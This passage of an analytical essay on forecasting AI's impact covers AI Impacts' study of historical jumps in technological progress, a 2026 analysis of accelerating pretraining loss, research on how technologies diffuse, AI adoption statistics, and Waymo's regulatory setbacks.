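Because of the last term, if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of normal progress arrives at once, the jump is zero. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a longer one "large". It also calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges, case by case, that the new point is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

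Explosives are the most extreme example. Their *relative effectiveness* is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of the explosive. It rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons took it to about 4,500. The size of the jump in years depends on how one extends the earlier trend:

| Earlier trend taken as | Rate before 1945 | Size of the leap from 2 to 4,500 | Years of progress |
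|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0015 a year | 4,498 units | about 3 million |
| Exponential | doubling every 500 years | 11.1 doublings | about 5,600 |

AI Impacts, which used more detailed data, puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Even the smaller figure is clearly not normal progress, so the choice makes no practical difference here. But it can decide less extreme cases. According to the group's account of its methods, AI Impacts (2019), researchers chose between a line and an exponential by judging which fitted better.

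The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. On an ordinary extrapolation of their growth, the ship was about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, and the jumps in the warships' own record disappear when measured against it.

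The hyperbola failed soon afterwards, as hyperbolas must. By many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

### What the study found

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers then looked for data and measured 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

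| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BCE | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
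| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub> | 1987 | warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

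On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year. At that rate, a single trend would have about a 2.5% chance of a jump over 25 years, and all 38 trends together would produce one roughly every 26 years. Although rare, these jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend, and for 38% in the trends that had at least one.

Nine of the ten events came after 1800, so an average rate over thousands of years may be too low for modern technology. Records are also much better after 1800, and researchers could not call a jump robust without good data from before the jump. Grace saw no obvious increase in the rate within the last two centuries. Seven of the nine robust jumps since 1900, counting moderate ones, had happened by 1960.

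### Why performance jumps

Some jumps happen because a technology improves steadily on one measure but can't compete on it until it passes a threshold on another. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, which the best ocean liners didn't average until around 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required at least 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement in aeroplane speed appeared in the Atlantic record all at once.

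The ballistic missile is a purer example of a sudden jump. It has no power for most of its flight and follows the path of a thrown object, so it can travel a long distance only if it starts out very fast. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aeroplane in AI Impacts' record before 1957 reached 288. The first missile able to make the crossing was therefore bound to break the record by a huge margin. It cut the minimum time for getting a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

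Jumps of this kind mainly surprise people who follow the wrong measure. Grace points out that a forecaster could have predicted this one, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds and anyone could calculate the speed a rocket needed to reach another continent.

A discovery in basic science can also make a jump possible. Chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release the much larger energy inside atomic nuclei. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission only a few years before 1945, so weapons designers had little time to approach the new level gradually. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, which is another threshold.

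Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, followed a similar course. Researchers discovered superconductivity in 1911 in mercury, which superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin (about -269°C). The record temperature for superconductivity then rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. In 1957 a new theory explained the effect, and physicists understood it to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. It was only 26 years ahead of the trend, but a related ceramic superconducted at over 90 kelvin the following year.

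Other jumps came from people spending far more than their predecessors had thought worthwhile. As far as Grace could tell, the *Great Eastern* was so big because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds, ran it at a loss for years and sold it to a company that used it to lay cable, including the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War sent shells about 25 miles high. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, but it was meant to frighten Parisians. Gunmakers may have been able to reach such heights for some time before they had a reason to.

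A sudden jump can result from both a new discovery and unusual spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and that spending helped turn new physics into a weapon so quickly. The distinction still matters to forecasters because outsiders can sometimes count the money, workers and equipment that large projects need, while an unexpected discovery may come without any such warning.

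### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Penicillin is one of the best-known medical breakthroughs, and treating syphilis was an important early use. AI Impacts found no jump in progress against American syphilis deaths or cases equal to even ten years at the earlier rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. An earlier drug worked about as well in patients who took it, though the treatment was very unpleasant. Penicillin's main advantage may have been that people could tolerate it, which counts of cases or deaths measure only indirectly.

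Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removed the seeds from cotton, probably put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, though the data are too poor for this to be a robust finding. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to have made jumps of over a thousand years each, but AI Impacts suspects this is because its data are missing earlier machines. US cotton production was growing very fast before Whitney's gin and continued to grow at the same pace afterwards.

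The printing press also failed the test. Book prices fell steeply after its introduction, but they seem to have fallen about as much a little earlier, when paper replaced parchment. Its clearest effect was to shorten the doubling time of book production in Western Europe from 104 years to 43.

An invention can therefore change society without a sudden jump in performance, and the *Great Eastern* was a sudden jump that didn't change society. A forecaster estimating whether AI will transform the economy can't assume that transformations are as common as jumps.

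### The choice of trends and measures

AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies that had jumped, so Grace treats 32%, the share of trends with a large, robust jump, as at best an upper limit for technology in general. The yearly rate of 0.1% has the same bias towards jumps, but it also averages in many early centuries when little happened. When AI Impacts pooled the years from all its trends, the rate fell to about 0.02%, because a few records that go back thousands of years account for most of the total.

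The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had shown a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He considered 12 of the jumps big. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, and so estimated that about 4 technologies in 50, or roughly 10%, ever have a large, robust jump.

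To estimate timing, Sempere left out printing and counted years from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later. Across eleven technologies, the first big jump came after an average of 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying this by a 10% chance of ever jumping gives about 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random. The match with AI Impacts' figure is weaker support than it appears, because that figure comes from trends chosen for their jumps. Sempere also treated a jump as equally likely in every year, though he recognised that new technologies might need some minimum time before one is possible.

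His judgements are the weakest part of the estimate, because he based them mostly on encyclopedia articles and, as he admitted, someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the topics he rated as plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three. If the same share of his 12 held up, about 5 technologies in 50 would have a large, robust jump, close to his guess of 4. This is only a partial check, because seven cases are too few to say much more.

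One of the AI Impacts researchers raised a different problem. Some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies, while others, such as condoms, are very narrow. A broad field is more likely to contain a jump somewhere, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower than 10%. Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24% of each, although medium ones were more common in the broad group. This partly answers the objection, but both groups were small and he sorted the entries himself.

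Critics have also questioned whether the distinction between sudden and gradual progress is useful. With hindsight and enough measures to choose from, a historian can nearly always find one that rose smoothly, but the people affected by a new technology may never have followed that measure. Europeans improved their ships over centuries, for example, but the Aztecs encountered the result all at once. This is a good reason to ask who would see a change coming. The measurements are still useful, because a forecaster who follows the right measure gets a warning that others miss.

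Whether an invention counts as a sudden jump can depend on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power for a given weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power for a given cost. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was much faster than a ship for the 140-character message that AI Impacts measured, but slower for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Four of the ten large, robust jumps are in how fast something could cross the Atlantic, where a new kind of vehicle or cable can set a new record in a single crossing.

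Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls *product features*, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the product. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for other trends. People can push one feature very far if they sacrifice others, as the makers of the Paris Gun sacrificed accuracy. Broader measures of usefulness should therefore improve more smoothly, although AI Impacts had few to compare.

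### Jumps that begin a faster trend

Grace found that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, in 1987 the record temperature for superconductors began to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before. The record for aircraft speed jumped by 19 years' worth of progress in 1956, and its average growth went from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year. Grace concluded that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump, but she called this a quick observation that needs checking.

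Some of the association comes from the method. When a trend suddenly becomes 14 times as steep, a year at the new rate adds 14 years' worth of progress at the old one. The next annual record is then 13 years ahead of the earlier trend and counts as a moderate jump, even if nothing special happened that year. The 1987 superconductor was more than an effect of the method, because its gain equaled about ten years of progress even at the new rate.

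Some jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. The Pyramid of Djoser began a burst of building in Egypt that raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The *Great Eastern* also had no larger successor for decades. The pyramids and the ship owed their size to extraordinary effort, which people can stop making, whereas a new class of materials remains available to later researchers. This suggests that forecasters should look at the cause of a jump before expecting further progress, although two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

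### Chess, image recognition and the loss record of 2026

AI Impacts checked two measures of AI and found no jump of ten years' progress in either. The rating of the best chess program rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 that put it four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was at most a few years ahead of the trend. However, the earlier ImageNet trend covered only two years of contests, so it was a poor guide to what would have happened without AlexNet.

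The ten-year threshold is also much harder to reach in a field that moves quickly. A jump of 1.4% is enough to put a measure ten years ahead if it doubles every 500 years, as the measure for explosives did, but a measure that doubles every year needs a thousandfold jump. AI could therefore advance in ways that seem abrupt to its users without producing a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

A newer test comes from *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text before its developers train it for particular tasks. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many words, so lower is better. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical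 probability of about 40% for the correct next word or piece of a word, and 0.76 to about 47%.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, so that AI developers could use the measure in shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

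The number of years ahead of the old trend follows directly. Each year at the new rate is worth 7.1 years at the old one, a net gain of 6.1 years. About 0.8 of a year passed between February and late November, so

years ahead = (7.1 − 1) × 0.8 ≈ 4.9

OpenAI's loss was therefore about five years ahead of its earlier trend, half the lead that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. Treating that trend as exponential raises the figure only to about five and a half years, because the loss has changed by a much smaller proportion than the power of explosives did.

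The ratio of 7.1 is uncertain. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll, reports that METR's estimates range from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, which puts the lead at between 2.4 and 7.2 years. An unnamed OpenAI model is somewhat further ahead than the fitted line. Its loss is about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the loss was still near 0.91 in February, that model is about six years ahead.

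But the old trend may be a poor baseline. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catch-up. AI Impacts' formula accounts for a pause only if the earlier rate is measured before it, but METR's line includes the stalled years, which makes the old rate look slower and the jump look bigger. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. Compared with that rate, the fall in 2026 is at most about twice as fast, and the lead shrinks to less than a year.

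The data may also be misleading. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss, and the sample of test code is small. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Anthropic's own loss curve, which its chief science officer published on 4 December (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), provides some independent support. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies use different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

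Loss also doesn't capture gains from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of this stage (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The date of the acceleration therefore depends on the measure. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four capability measures sped up around the time that reasoning models arrived, more than a year before the break in OpenAI's loss. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, didn't speed up. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in two broad capability indexes matching the one in loss.

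If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the new rate, it will be ten years ahead of METR's old trend in about autumn 2027. Even then, it might not count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' definition, which requires the gain to come in a single advance. So far, the improvement has been spread across several models. It looks more like the change in book production after printing, when the growth rate rose without a clear jump.

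## How long inventions take to spread

Better AI models affect the economy only when people and businesses use them, and most inventions have taken decades to come into wide use. A timeline might date electric power to 1882, when Edison opened a power station in New York, but electric motors did not drive half of American factory machinery until about 1920.

### The logistic curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve, and the standard formula for it is the *logistic* equation:

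share of adopters in year *t* = *K* ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*b*(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

*K* is the ceiling, the share of people or firms that will ever adopt. Adoption reaches half the ceiling in year *m*, and *b* sets the speed. The constant e is about 2.718.

Suppose everyone eventually adopts, so that *K* is 100%. The number of adopters divided by the number of non-adopters then grows by a constant factor, e<sup>*b*</sup>, every year. This ratio is 1 to 9 when 10% have adopted and 9 to 1 when 90% have, so it has to grow 81-fold in between. The time this takes is

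years from 10% to 90% = ln 81 ÷ *b* ≈ 4.4 ÷ *b*

If *b* is 0.5, adoption takes 8.8 years to rise from 10% to 90%. With a midpoint in year 10, adoption is below 1% in year 0, reaches 10% in the middle of year 5 and passes 90% in year 14. More than a third of the time to 90% goes by before adoption reaches 10%.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) sorts explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve into two groups. In the first, people learn from or respond to those who have already adopted. Few people adopt at first because there are few users to learn from, and few adopt at the end because hardly anyone is left. In the second, adopters differ from one another. For example, large firms might gain enough to buy an expensive machine at once, while smaller ones wait for the price to fall. The difference matters for forecasting because adoption driven by falling prices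 can stop partway if prices stop falling.

The ceiling is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate early on. Modis's forecast that American internet use had peaked at 72% failed for this reason.

### Hybrid corn

The economist Zvi Griliches made the first careful measurements of this kind. He studied hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines and which yields more than ordinary seed. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to its share of corn acreage in each American state and in smaller farming districts. He described each area with three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it went and where it levelled off.

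Farmers in Iowa went from 10% to 90% hybrid corn in about four years, which implies a *b* of about 1.1. Farmers in Alabama started roughly a decade later and took longer. Much of the delay came from the wait for suitable seed, not from farmers being slow to decide. A hybrid suited to Iowa grew poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new seed for each region, and they began where they expected to sell the most. Once suitable seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where it raised their profits more.

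Griliches (1960) found similar curves for farm machines such as corn pickers and balers. His work suggests that a single date for hybrid corn would be misleading even within one country, because some farmers got a usable version many years after others.

### How long technologies took to reach each country

Griliches had good records of who had adopted, but most countries have only totals, such as the number of telephones or the tonnage of steamships. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that these totals do not follow a logistic curve. Firms can keep installing telephones after every firm has one.

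Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, worked out from such totals when 15 technologies had arrived in 166 countries. The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They inferred the arrival date from the shape of the curve. In simplified form, their equation is

log of use = constant + effect of income + steady trend + *c* × ln(*t* − *T*)

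*T* is the year of arrival and *c* is a constant estimated from American data. The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens. The logarithm goes up by 0.69 between one and two years after arrival, but by only 0.02 between 50 and 51 years. If use in a country is still climbing steeply but its growth is slowing fast, the technology probably arrived recently. The amount of use doesn't affect the estimate of the arrival year.

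An earlier version of Comin and Hobijn's paper from 2008 dates the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so even the United States lagged by 25 years.

The average lag across all technologies and countries was 45 years, but it was much shorter for newer technologies. In the 2008 version, a technology invented ten years later had a lag 4.3 years shorter on average. This trend was about the same before and after 1950, so lags began shrinking long before computers.

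The 2008 version discarded almost a third of the estimates because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Removing these impossibly short lags while keeping the very long ones raises the average lag.

The other problem makes recent technologies seem to have spread faster than they did. A country was included only if it had more than ten years of data by 2003. This literature dates the internet to 1983, so the average leaves out countries that got it after about 1993, and the lags it includes cannot be much longer than ten years. This cannot explain the whole trend, though. A later study by Comin and Martí Mestieri put the average lag at 110 years for steam and motor ships and 36 years for cars, and both are old enough for late adopters to appear in the data.

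### Arrival and depth of use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) also measured how much each country used a technology after it arrived. It covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and compared 17 rich "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, with the rest. The figures below come from its fitted trends.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Depth of use elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
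|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

New technologies now reach poor countries only a little later than rich ones, but the gap in how much people use them has widened. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a growth model, the income gap between rich and poor countries grew 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9-fold in reality. Late arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lower use explained it in the twentieth.

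Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer technologies and found the gap in use closing for mobile networks. They estimate that developing economies use 4G at 135% of the level in advanced economies. However, their data for mobile networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The result therefore shows that networks have spread widely, but it doesn't show that people in developing economies use them as much as people in advanced economies do.

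Generative AI had almost no adoption lag in this sense. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, mainly because people already had the internet access it requires. Countries differ in how much they use generative AI. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), Singapore's share of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude was 4.6 times its share of working-age people, while Nigeria's was 0.2 times, a 23-fold difference. These figures cover only Claude, so they partly reflect where it is popular.

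### Why productivity gains come late

Even after a technology is widely used, it may take a long time to raise output. The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of this delay in his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Around 1900, nearly twenty years after Edison's power station opened, electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery. The big rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

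David argued that factories had to change before electricity could help them much. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This meant rebuilding the factory, and few owners wanted to do that while the old one still worked.

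James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year or less to British productivity growth until 1830. By his estimates, its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870. The main cause of this delay, unlike the one David described, was that early engines burned so much coal that water power was often cheaper. Steam became economical for most uses only after engineers developed efficient high-pressure engines.

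AI is improving far faster than steam engines did, so a delay like the one Crafts described should be much shorter. Faster improvement does less to shorten the delay David described, because firms still have to reorganise around the new technology. They might even put off reorganising if they expect next year's models to need a different arrangement.

Reorganisation can also distort productivity statistics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), discusses this effect, known as the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a company's staff spend a year redesigning their work around AI. The statistics count their hours but mostly leave out the new way of working they produced, so measured productivity dips. It rises later, when the company starts to benefit. We would therefore expect flat productivity figures early in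 a major transition, but also if AI had little effect.

### AI use in 2026

Surveys of AI use measure very different things:

| What the figure measures | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people worldwide who use generative AI | 18.8% | second quarter of 2026 |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | second quarter of 2026 |
| US businesses with employees that use AI for any purpose | 24% | October 2026 |
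| US working hours that people spend using generative AI | 5.7% | August 2025 |
| Yearly growth in US output per hour | 2.1% | third quarter of 2026 |

The first and last figures are Microsoft's estimate and the official productivity statistic. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports the figure for workers, which comes from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. It was 33% in mid-2024. It includes people who use AI for work only occasionally, so the economists also asked how much time people spent using it. The estimated share of working hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. The August estimate is more than a year old, and AI agents can now work for hours without anyone watching, so time spent using AI may no longer be a good guide to how much work it does.

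AI use is also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, reported at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems but estimated that fewer than 10% of people used AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Official figures quoted in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) show that in 2025, 48.7% of people in the EU with higher education had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 22.4% of those with little or no formal education.

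The business figure comes from the US Census Bureau. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10% did in October 2025. The next month, the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure was 17%. Joining the two series would make this change of wording look like a sudden jump in adoption.

The newer series rose from 17% to 24% in eleven months. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100% (*b* = 0.47) and 50% (*b* = 0.64) both fit these two points exactly, so the data so far can't show which is right. The first curve reaches 63% in spring 2030, and the second reaches 45%.

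A rough calculation shows why this might not show up in productivity yet. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of Korean workers, found that generative AI saved its users 3.8% of their time. If the 45% of American workers who use it saved as much, they would save about 1.7% of all American working hours. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, this is about half a percentage point a year, which ordinary ups and downs in productivity could easily hide. The Korean workers also mostly used the time they saved to lighten their workload, so their employers got little extra output.

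Danish employment records are consistent with this. According to Esposito and Zhang, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours two years after AI adoption, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. The Danish study dates from 2025, so it covers much weaker AI than the models of late 2026.

### Which year to count from

Claims that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Esposito and Zhang divide each technology's early history into three stages: a scientific or engineering breakthrough, a first usable product, and a product that became the mass standard. For AI, they choose the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and ChatGPT in 2022.

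In 1993, 46% of employed Americans used a computer at work. Almost the same share used generative AI for their jobs in 2026.

| Counting from | Personal computer | Years to 46% | AI | Years to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | microprocessor, 1971 | 22 | AlexNet, 2012 | 13.5 |
| First usable product | Apple II and its rivals, 1977 | 16 | GPT-2, 2019 | 7 |
| Mass standard | IBM PC, 1981 | 12 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3.5 |

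AI spread faster than the computer in every row of the table, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.4. The gap looks larger if the comparison starts at different stages. AI reached 45% adoption after ChatGPT's release in less than a quarter of the time the computer took to reach 46% after the Apple II's release, but that comparison leaves out AI's early years and includes the computer's.

The internet spread at a pace closer to AI's. In 2001, six years after it opened to commercial use, 42% of employed Americans used it at work. AI spread about as fast if the count starts with GPT-2, as Esposito and Zhang prefer, and nearly twice as fast if it starts with ChatGPT. Appel and colleagues, who count from ChatGPT, say that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five.

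GPT-2 is a questionable choice for the first usable product because it mainly interested researchers and enthusiasts, whereas thousands of households and small businesses bought an Apple II for everyday tasks. Counting from 2022 is fairer for measuring how quickly people adopt a product once it is easy to use, but counting from 2012 is better for estimating how long a future breakthrough in AI research might take to reach most workers. Counted from 2012, AI took more than a decade, although the next breakthrough would spread more easily because the products and customers already exist.

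All these comparisons are based on numbers of users, so they don't show that AI is changing how businesses work faster than computers did. The figures on hours and output are too recent to show whether it is.

### Does AI have to wait for institutions?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean that it resembles electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion. Methods can improve within months, but diffusion takes much longer because people have to learn new habits, companies have to reorganise, and lawmakers have to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

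"AI as Normal Technology" predicts the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital can't safely experiment with a system that is only usually right, so it needs tests, supervision and legal approval. The paper also notes that fast growth in the number of users is weak evidence of how heavily people use AI. In 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

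Their opponents reply that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike earlier technologies, could install itself. Engineers had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but such an AI could study how a company works, write the software to connect its systems and train the staff. Sarma and colleagues attribute this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, among others. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the similar point that skilled workers used to figure out how to apply new technologies, and AI might now do that job itself. If so, the historical record would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because all its examples are technologies that people had to integrate themselves.

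The reply is convincing for only some obstacles. Appel and colleagues found that complicated business tasks require a lot of background information, and suggested that firms may have to spend heavily on organising their data first. AI could do much of this work if the information is in files. If only employees know it, someone has to get them to share it, and they may not want to help automate their own jobs. AI can prepare an application to a regulator, but it can't approve it or take legal responsibility for an accident.

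Some institutions move faster than others. WIPO reports that genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of the cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process. Competition could also push governments to approve AI faster, especially if they think other countries are gaining an advantage.

AI can also spread through new firms, which can build their work around it from the start instead of slowly reorganising. Esposito and Zhang calculate that American firms founded in 1978 or later, early in the age of the personal computer, had 42% of all employees by 1998. Companies that failed to adapt to computers could therefore lose ground to newer ones. But new firms took twenty years to reach that share, and many had little to do with computers. Studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find 10% to 20% more new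 firms in the industries where AI helps founders most, so a similar shift may have begun with AI.

Comparing firms over time would give better evidence on this question. If AI can integrate itself into businesses, the time between a model's release and its deep use in business should shrink as models improve.

### Driverless cars as a test

Driverless cars are a useful test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because the technology works, there is plenty of demand, and governments control where companies can operate the cars. Google started its driverless car project, now the separate company Waymo, in 2009. Waymo gave about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Weekly rides therefore grew fivefold in a little over two years, doubling about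 once a year.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, seventeen years after the project began. Americans drive about that far every 45 minutes, so driverless cars are still at the bottom of the adoption S-curve.

Safety no longer looks like the main reason. Fortune reports Waymo's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over those miles. Waymo has an interest in the result, but its choice of comparison alone would be unlikely to produce so large a difference. There is too little data to compare deaths reliably, because at the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

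On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

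The ban supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. A California regulator stopped part of the service even though the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, because it judged them on particular failures as well as on averages. But part of the delay came from the technology, and better AI could remove that part. The cars made mistakes that few human drivers would make, and the regulator would have had no reason to act if they had handled road closures reliably.

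Other delays would remain even if the software were perfect. Waymo has to buy and equip cars, build depots and get permission to operate in new places. A chatbot needs none of this, which is why ChatGPT could reach almost every country within days while Waymo expands city by city. A forecast for AI as a whole has to allow for both kinds of product, and an average adoption time would describe neither well.

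## How often transformative technologies arrive

A forecaster who distrusts curves fitted to the past can instead count how often something similar has happened. The *base rate* is the number of events divided by the number of years or cases, and the *reference class* is the set of past cases included in the count. If a river has flooded a town four times in 200 years, the base rate is 2% a year. If three of those floods came in the last 50 years, after builders paved over the fields upstream, the rate for that period is 6% a year. Both rates are correct, so the forecaster needs something other than the flood counts to judge which past years next year will resemble.

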